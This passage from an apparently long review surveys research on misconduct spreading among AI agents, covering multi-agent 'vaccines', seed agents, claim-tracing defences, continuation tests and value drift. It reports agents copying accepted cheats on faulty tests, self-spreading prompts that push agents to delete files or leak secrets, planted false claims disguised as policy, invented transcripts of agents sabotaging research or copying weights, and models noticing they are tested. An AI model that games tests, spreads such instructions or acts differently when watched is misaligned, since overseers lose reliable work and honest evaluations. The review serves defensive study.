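The loss of cooperation came from the written instructions, not from the vaccines. The paper's abstract misleadingly attributes the loss to the defences in general. The review *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also interprets the result as showing that vaccines preserved cooperation.

Each safety figure comes from 180 runs, so its margin of error is roughly four to six percentage points. The active vaccine's gain of 13 points is therefore fairly secure, but the passive vaccine's gain of seven could be chance. The data also can't establish that the active vaccine made agents safer than the written instructions did. Its clear advantage over the instructions is that agents remained willing to help.

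The averages combine very different results from different models. When instructed to watch and alert others, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion but accepted only 17% of the harmless requests, down from 92%. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, reducing its share of runs without an explosion from 86% to 67%. For GPT-4o mini, a memory of refusing made no difference, while a memory of both refusing and warning others raised that share from 50% to 86%.

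Cheating persisted in Vaid's experiments because agents tend to continue a pattern already in their context, and vaccines may work for the same reason. If so, clearing or summarising the context could remove the protection, and an operator would have to insert the memory again each time. A memory of refusing a suspicious order may also not help against a bad example that contains no order.

Peigné and colleagues used simple attacks, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well a team works. All five models were OpenAI versions from 2024, and no one seems to have published a repeat on newer ones, so it is unclear whether current models still become so uncooperative after a written warning. This matters for the mind-virus warning, which is also a written instruction.

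### Seed agents

Some researchers have tried to use social influence instead of blocking it. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained "seed agents" to cooperate and to persuade others to do the same, using a team version of the prisoner's dilemma. In each of ten rounds, the five members of a team discuss their move, then decide by majority vote. Two cooperating teams gain 3 points each, and two defecting teams lose 3 each. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds count for three, five and ten times as much, which makes betrayal more tempting.

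A larger model, Kimi-K2, played thousands of these games and wrote out arguments for cooperating. The researchers kept the cases in which it cooperated on principle and fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-14B on them. With one of these fine-tuned seed agents among four ordinary Qwen agents, the cooperation rate rose from 24.8% to 62.2%.

Part of this increase comes from the seed's own vote. Suppose each ordinary agent independently votes to cooperate 36% of the time. A team of five then cooperates in about 25% of rounds. Replacing one member with a seed that always votes to cooperate raises this to about 45%, even if the other four are no more likely to cooperate. Three seeds are already a majority, so high cooperation in such teams shows little about the other two members.

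To test whether the seeds' arguments mattered, Hsing and colleagues let seeds state their votes but not their reasons. Cooperation with one silent seed was only 38%. With three or four, it was exactly 50%, even though their votes should have decided every round. The two teams' combined score was zero, as it would be if one team always cooperated and the other always defected. The 50% may therefore be an average of a team with seeds and a team without them, in which case the comparison does not isolate the effect of the arguments.

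Larger teams provide better evidence of influence because a single agent's vote counts for less. In two scenarios not used in training, one seed raised cooperation from about 41% to 99% in teams of ten and from 56% to 99% in teams of 15. Each result comes from five runs per scenario. Hsing and colleagues recommend that seeds make up about 20% of teams of ten or more, although one seed was enough for a team of ten in these scenarios. In teams of five, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in one scenario but only from 32% to 36% in the other.

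Seeds had much less effect when agents met in pairs. In a simulated world of 100 agents that had to trade sugar and spice to survive, 35% of attempted trades between ordinary agents succeeded when there were no seeds, and 38% succeeded when seeds made up half the population. The difference was larger late in the simulation, when the success rate was 55% with seeds and 18% without. An argument in a team discussion reaches everyone at once, but in pairs, many ordinary agents had several failed trades before they met enough cooperative partners, and by then they had become more selfish. The study's most striking trading result, 91.5% success against 21.6%, comes from comparing a population of only trained agents with one that had none. It shows that the training carried over to a new setting, but not that cooperation spread to untrained agents.

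Some of the effect remained after the researchers replaced three seeds with ordinary agents. Cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5%, still far above the usual rate. However, the remaining agents could see the previous round's result, so they may have been continuing a successful pattern rather than following a norm they had adopted.

Hsing and colleagues warn that the method would spread bad conduct equally well. To test this, they trained a seed to argue for defection and placed it among agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, whose cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. They add that spreading cooperation is harmful if the agents cooperate on something harmful. OpenAI's wiki agents, for instance, cooperated very effectively to pass a test dishonestly.

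Seeds also depend on the openness to influence that the other protections try to reduce. If one good agent can change a group so much, one bad agent can too. An agent trained to distrust its colleagues might not listen to a seed.

### Why some models resist

Some released models are hard to sway without any added protection. Papadopoulos and colleagues could not create a self-spreading text that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, even when the act it called for was harmless. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its standing instructions were empty. Both models treated self-replication as a sign of harm, and the researchers suggest that Sonnet behaves as if the warning were always in its instructions. Resistance can also depend on the act. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on an instruction to delete files but not one to leak secrets, despite the researchers' repeated attempts.

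An agent that resists one kind of influence may still be swayed by another. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test whenever Vaid showed it a cheat that had been accepted, but it wrote less secure code when similar code in the project was insecure. Vaid suggests that alignment training may partly explain why models differ, but tested only one Anthropic model.

Comparing released models can't show which training makes them resistant, because they differ in size, data and training methods, and developers don't publish the full details. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect training against jailbreaks to help agents resist harmful ideas, since an agent has to abandon its rules to adopt them. That would not explain why Sonnet also refuses to spread harmless ideas.

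A better test would train copies of one base model in different ways and then expose them all to the same bad examples. Hsing and colleagues ran a small experiment like this on cooperation. Their seeds were copies of a Qwen model fine-tuned on arguments for cooperating. For comparison, they used the same method to fine-tune the same model on general reasoning problems. Teams made up entirely of these comparison agents cooperated in 31% of rounds, compared with 95.6% for teams of seeds, so the content of the training data made the difference. But the experiment measured how readily agents cooperate, not how well they resist a colleague who cheats.

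## Changing what agents see and testing them in groups

Operators often can't retrain the models they use, but they can control what their agents see of one another's work. A simple measure is to have a reviewer check work before the system labels it accepted. Vaid replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code, and the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that then saw one (59 of 172) cheated.

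### Rejected work that stays in view

Vaid made other edits to the record. The table shows how many agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, with and without each edit.

| Edit to the record | Model | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line reversing the acceptance after an audit | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 68% |
| Note that the test is faulty | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| Note that the test is faulty | GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% | 32% |
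| Note that the test is faulty | GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 81% |
| Header stating that the record is for information only | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 80% |

The audit line also stated that the cheater had been penalised, so part of its effect may come from the prospect of a penalty. The note about the faulty test worked better on two of the models, but an operator who knows that a test is faulty would normally fix it.

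Even the best of these edits left about a third of agents cheating, because they could still see the cheat and copy it. The obvious next step is to hide rejected work from agents, which Vaid names as a question for future research. This would probably help, since the earlier experiments suggest that most of a cheat's influence comes from its text being in an agent's context.

But deleting the cheats would not make the record harmless, because the remaining honest failures would still show that honest work doesn't pass. Agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated in 14% of cases, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. Vaid's other recommendation addresses this more directly. The system would accept code only after it passes hidden tests, which agents can't see and so can't easily target. Vaid didn't test that either, and it works only if the hidden tests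 are correct.

### Warnings from honest agents

An honest agent can also warn its teammates. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a cheat with no label. When an honest teammate posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule against cheating, 18 of 84 did. In another experiment, with one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated when no one warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after a second warning.

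Warnings also reduced cheating in the networks of 256 agents, where Vaid had planted 64 honest agents. After three rounds, 12% of agents cheated when the honest ones posted warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

None of those cheats carried an "accepted" label. When Vaid compared the two cases directly, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, and 82% cheated after the identical warning about one labelled "accepted". Vaid concludes that a warning should reach the team before the system accepts the work. But the experiment varied the label, not the order of events, so it doesn't show whether a later acceptance would undo the warning's effect.

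Timing still matters in practice, because an automatic check can accept a cheat as soon as an agent submits it. A later warning then has to counter evidence that the system doesn't enforce the rule. An operator could delay the label for a round to give honest agents time to object, though this is an inference from Vaid's results that the experiments didn't test.

The agents also have to notice the warning. When the record held an accepted cheat, adding an honest agent's note about why it had given up made almost no difference (78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without the note). Vaid supplied all these warnings, and agents may rarely send one on their own, as in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues.

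### Tracing where a claim came from

A reviewer that judges each message separately can miss a false claim that several agents have already repeated. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a program that sits between the agents and records which earlier claims each claim came from. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with those it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the program blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. Depending on the setting, it checks uncertain claims against a knowledge base or passes them on with a tag.

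To test this, the researchers planted one false claim in teams of agents working on data analysis, mathematics or general knowledge questions. Without a defence, the claim usually didn't reach the final result if it was simply stated. When the researchers presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix, it reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the six software frameworks. They then tested the defence in three of the frameworks. In the table, a claim counts as contained if it didn't corrupt the final result. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, and their number largely determines the cost.

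| Defence | Runs contained | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent checks its own messages | 32% | 101 s | 13,212 |
| Tracing, with uncertain claims tagged | 89% | 150 s | 20,789 |
| Tracing, with checks on central agents' uncertain claims | 93% | 179 s | 30,947 |
| Tracing, with checks on all uncertain claims | 94% | 215 s | 56,314 |

The paper's abstract calls the 32% a baseline, which could suggest that it is the result with no defence. These averages understate the benefit of tracing because they include the bare claims, which mostly fail anyway. Self-checks contained 6% of the disguised claims, while tracing contained 86% to 93%. The results were less reliable in the LangGraph framework, where containment ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task, the attack and the setting.

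The most useful result for other defences came from a test in which the program still detected false claims but no longer blocked them. It contained only 3.1% of attacks, compared with 2.2% with no defence. This is the closest evidence for removing rejected work from agents' view, although it concerns facts, not code.

Xie and colleagues also argue that late correction is worse than early correction. On average, corrections at the second step of a workflow came after one round of corrupted work, and corrections at the sixth step came after 3.9 rounds. But this measure counts the corrupted rounds before the correction, so it would rise even if late corrections worked perfectly.

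The method would do less against harmful values or cheating. In Vaid's experiments, the statement "The system accepted this code" led agents to cheat, but it was true, so a program that checks facts would let it through. Such a program also can't look up whether passing a test matters more than writing correct code. The method could still help investigators by rebuilding the family tree from old logs and finding which agent made a claim first, although that alone wouldn't prove that the others copied it.

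### Who reads whom

The structure of a group affects how far a false claim spreads. Xie and colleagues planted the same error in different places in two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the others. The error reached every agent when it started with the central agent, but only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other when it started with a worker. Careful checking is therefore most valuable at the centre. In the table, checking only the central agents' uncertain claims worked almost as well as checking everyone's and used 55% of the tokens.

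Their model extends the contagion threshold to groups of any shape. In each round, an agent adopts a claim from each colleague it reads that holds the claim, with probability $\beta$, and an agent that holds it drops it with probability $\delta$. A rare claim then grows if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta,$$

where $A$ is a table of who reads whom and $\rho(A)$ is its largest eigenvalue, a measure of how densely the group is connected. For ten agents, $\rho$ is 9 if everyone reads everyone, 3 if nine workers exchange messages only with a coordinator, and 1 if each agent reads one neighbour in a ring. If agents drop the claim 30% of the time, it spreads once $\beta$ exceeds 3.3%, 10% and 30% respectively.

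The condition describes sustained growth, so an error can still pass once through a group that doesn't meet it. For example, $\rho$ is zero in a strictly one-way chain, but chains are not necessarily safe. The error eventually reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, including at least one of the two chains.

In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 34% of agents when the links were random and 26% on the grid, where neighbours shared neighbours, but there were too few networks to establish a difference. Another experiment gives a reason to expect one. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, while seeing three raised it only slightly more, to 100% and 68%. Since the first example causes most of the increase, links that show an agent the same cheat several times add little to the spread.

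Cutting links between agents also blocks warnings that honest agents would send through them. No experiment described here measured whether the lost corrections outweigh the added protection.

### Mixing models and choosing teachers

Since copies of one base model tend to share weaknesses, an operator could build a team from several models. Vaid's results suggest how much this might help. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat, while most of the other models did so readily. If a share $f$ of the agents run on a model that never copies, each cheater has fewer colleagues to influence, and the number of new cheaters it produces falls from $R$ to $(1-f)R$. The spread stops when

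$$f > 1 - \frac{1}{R}.$$

By the earlier rough estimates for the 256-agent networks, this requires 23% of agents to be resistant on the grid ($R = 1.3$) and 55% in the random network ($R = 2.2$).

This is an inference, because Vaid tested each model separately, not in mixed teams. It also assumes that the resistant model stays resistant, but even Opus 5.5 wrote less secure code alongside insecure examples. A mixed team is protected only where its members' weaknesses differ. An operator who keeps the agents with the best scores may also gradually remove the honest model. The results from Emergence AI's mixed world are not conclusive either way, because its characters differed as well as its models.

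The corresponding precaution for training data is to use a teacher model unrelated to the student. The evidence for this is more direct, because in the subliminal learning experiments a teacher's number sequences usually had no effect on a student with a different origin.

But those experiments used narrow data from a single teacher, so they don't directly show that the precaution would protect a developer who trains on ordinary text from many agents. That developer would still have to filter the data.

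### Placing a model in work already gone wrong

Before releasing a model, developers usually test it from a clean start. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that such tests can miss harmful aims that a model might develop only in rare situations during real use. Those aims could then spread to other copies through shared code, memory files or the internet. Redwood considers this the most plausible near-term route to a model that consistently works against its developers, though still quite unlikely with the models of the time.

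Redwood Research reviewed what five AI companies had published about the risks of particular models. Only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos discussed misalignment spreading during use, and its overall conclusions did not refer back to that discussion. The report's main reassurance was that Mythos could not plan and act stealthily enough to go unnoticed. Redwood largely agreed but expected this argument to stop working soon, as models improve.

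*Continuation tests* are meant to fill this gap. Researchers place a model in the middle of a task in which someone has already misbehaved, and check whether it continues the misconduct, stops, or reports it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, describe such a test in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). It used 500 invented transcripts in which an AI agent does something plainly harmful, such as sabotaging research or copying a model's weights without permission. The researchers cut each transcript off partway, presented it to a model as its own earlier work, and let it take one more turn. Another model then graded that turn.

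GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models generally did better, even when they were smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 92%, and the slightly older but larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 76%. Models reported the misconduct far less often, and a model that returns to its proper task without reporting it leaves the damage in place for the next agent. Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged the earlier misconduct in about 48% of cases, and most models did so in less than 10%.

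Misconduct may still spread among agents that score 94%. If agents also continued the misconduct they saw in one another's work 6% of the time, and each agent had 20 readers, every case would lead to 1.2 more on average, which is above the contagion threshold of 1.

Tests that present a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt may also understate the influence of colleagues. In one of Vaid's experiments, all 84 agents copied a cheat that appeared as a teammate's work, but only 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared as their own earlier attempt.

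Instructions can also affect whether models follow earlier harmful decisions with more harm. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios in which three harmful decisions had already been made, and asked them to choose the next action from two safe and two harmful options. Under neutral instructions, several developers' flagship models never chose a harmful option, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76% of scenarios. When told to stay consistent with the earlier decisions, most of the flagships also chose harmful options. The same instruction had little effect when the earlier decisions were safe.

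The Gemini figure fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado shuffled the options, so the original figure partly reflects a preference for a position in the list. The models also had to answer without reasoning where possible. The instruction's effect still matters for working agents, because operators often tell them to follow an existing project's conventions.

### Models that notice the test

A model may realise that it didn't write the history it was given. If it then behaves better than it would in a real case, the test makes it look safer than it is. After the continuation test, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether they had written the earlier messages. In 88% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered that it had not.

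That figure can't show how well Opus recognises planted text, because the researchers had no genuine transcripts of Opus misbehaving this badly to compare. Opus might disown any misconduct, including its own. In a separate test on ordinary programming work, its successor Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Small technical traces can also reveal that a model is being tested. The testing software had inserted hidden formatting tags into some messages, and removing them changed the models' answers.

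For a cleaner measure, the researchers used harmless questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters, and planted text arguing for the option it normally rejected. Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on how the researchers made them, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. With more explicit prompting, it recognised up to 95% of one kind of insertion.

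A model may also refuse to continue planted text without noticing that it was planted. Opus returned to its normal position in 87% of cases when the text concerned ethics or power-seeking, compared with 49% when it concerned games. Yet it could tell planted text from its own with only 53% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. At least on these short questions, it rejected the content without recognising that someone else had written it. This makes the good scores on continuation tests somewhat more credible, but it doesn't show that the same holds for long transcripts full of tool use.

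Testers can make planted text harder to spot by imitating the model's own style. When Wang and colleagues did this, the share of planted text that Opus recognised fell from between 9% and 35% to at most 6%. Vaid recommends a different test, in which agents can see other agents' graded work. If those agents are live and start from an empty record, testers don't have to fake a history, but they do have to wait for misconduct to arise.

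### When resisting drift blocks improvement

Protections against drift favour whatever the group already believes or does. The tracing program, for example, blocks claims that contradict confirmed ones, so if it has confirmed a mistake, it will block the correction.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine this cost in a simulation of people with personal AI assistants. The three Google DeepMind researchers describe a person's values by a point $V$, the assistant's picture of those values by $M$, and the values that suit current social conditions by $E$. In the simplest version, with one person and one assistant,

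$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = \lambda(V-M).$$

The assistant pulls the person towards its picture with strength $\alpha$, the person adapts to conditions at rate $w$, and the assistant updates its picture at rate $\lambda$. If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, all three eventually move at that speed. The second equation then puts the assistant's picture $v/\lambda$ behind the person, and substituting this into the first gives the distance between the person and current conditions:

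$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With the simulation's standard settings ($\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$), the person is 40 time steps behind. The lag would be 20 steps without the assistant's pull and 120 with $\alpha = 0.5$. In simulations of 1,000 people, a stronger pull also made them do worse and slowed their recovery after a sudden change in conditions.

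The proposed remedy is for the assistant to influence a person less when their values no longer fit their surroundings, and to update its picture of the person faster. If it only reduces its influence, it will later use an outdated picture and steer the person back toward their old values.

Anchoring is harmful in the model largely because the model assumes that conditions determine the best values and that people do worse the further their values are from the best ones. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical recommendations and that resisting a social change can be a moral duty. If $E$ stood for the norms of a team that had come to accept cheating, the same formula would measure how long an honest agent resists them. The proposed remedy would then be harmful, because an agent that loosened its values whenever they differed from its group's would be easy to corrupt.

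The simulation therefore gives an idea of how much anchoring delays change, but other evidence is needed to judge whether a change is an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values change should give weight to past, present and expected future values. His argument is a reason not to freeze today's values, but it doesn't establish which future values deserve weight, and future values could be corrupted.

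How the change came about is a better guide. Suppose a team of coding agents stops reporting faulty tests. If it stopped because the operator now repairs them automatically, the reports are no longer needed. But if it stopped because accepted cheats appeared in the record, the reports are still as useful as before. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by varying things that give no reason for the new rule, such as how many other agents follow it, who spoke first or which entries are labeled "accepted". A change that disappears when these vary is drift. The groups that switched political opinions after stubborn agents joined them would count as drifting under this test, since they had heard no argument.

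A persuasive argument for a new rule can also be misleading, so it needs a separate check. The experimenter could present the argument to agents that have not seen the group's history. But copies of the same model may fall for the same bad argument, so the people responsible for the agents also need to review it, along with a record of how the change spread. During this review, the agents keep following the old rule, even if the new one is better. If following the old rule would do serious harm, such as exposing customers' data, an agent can stop and ask without adopting a new rule on its own.
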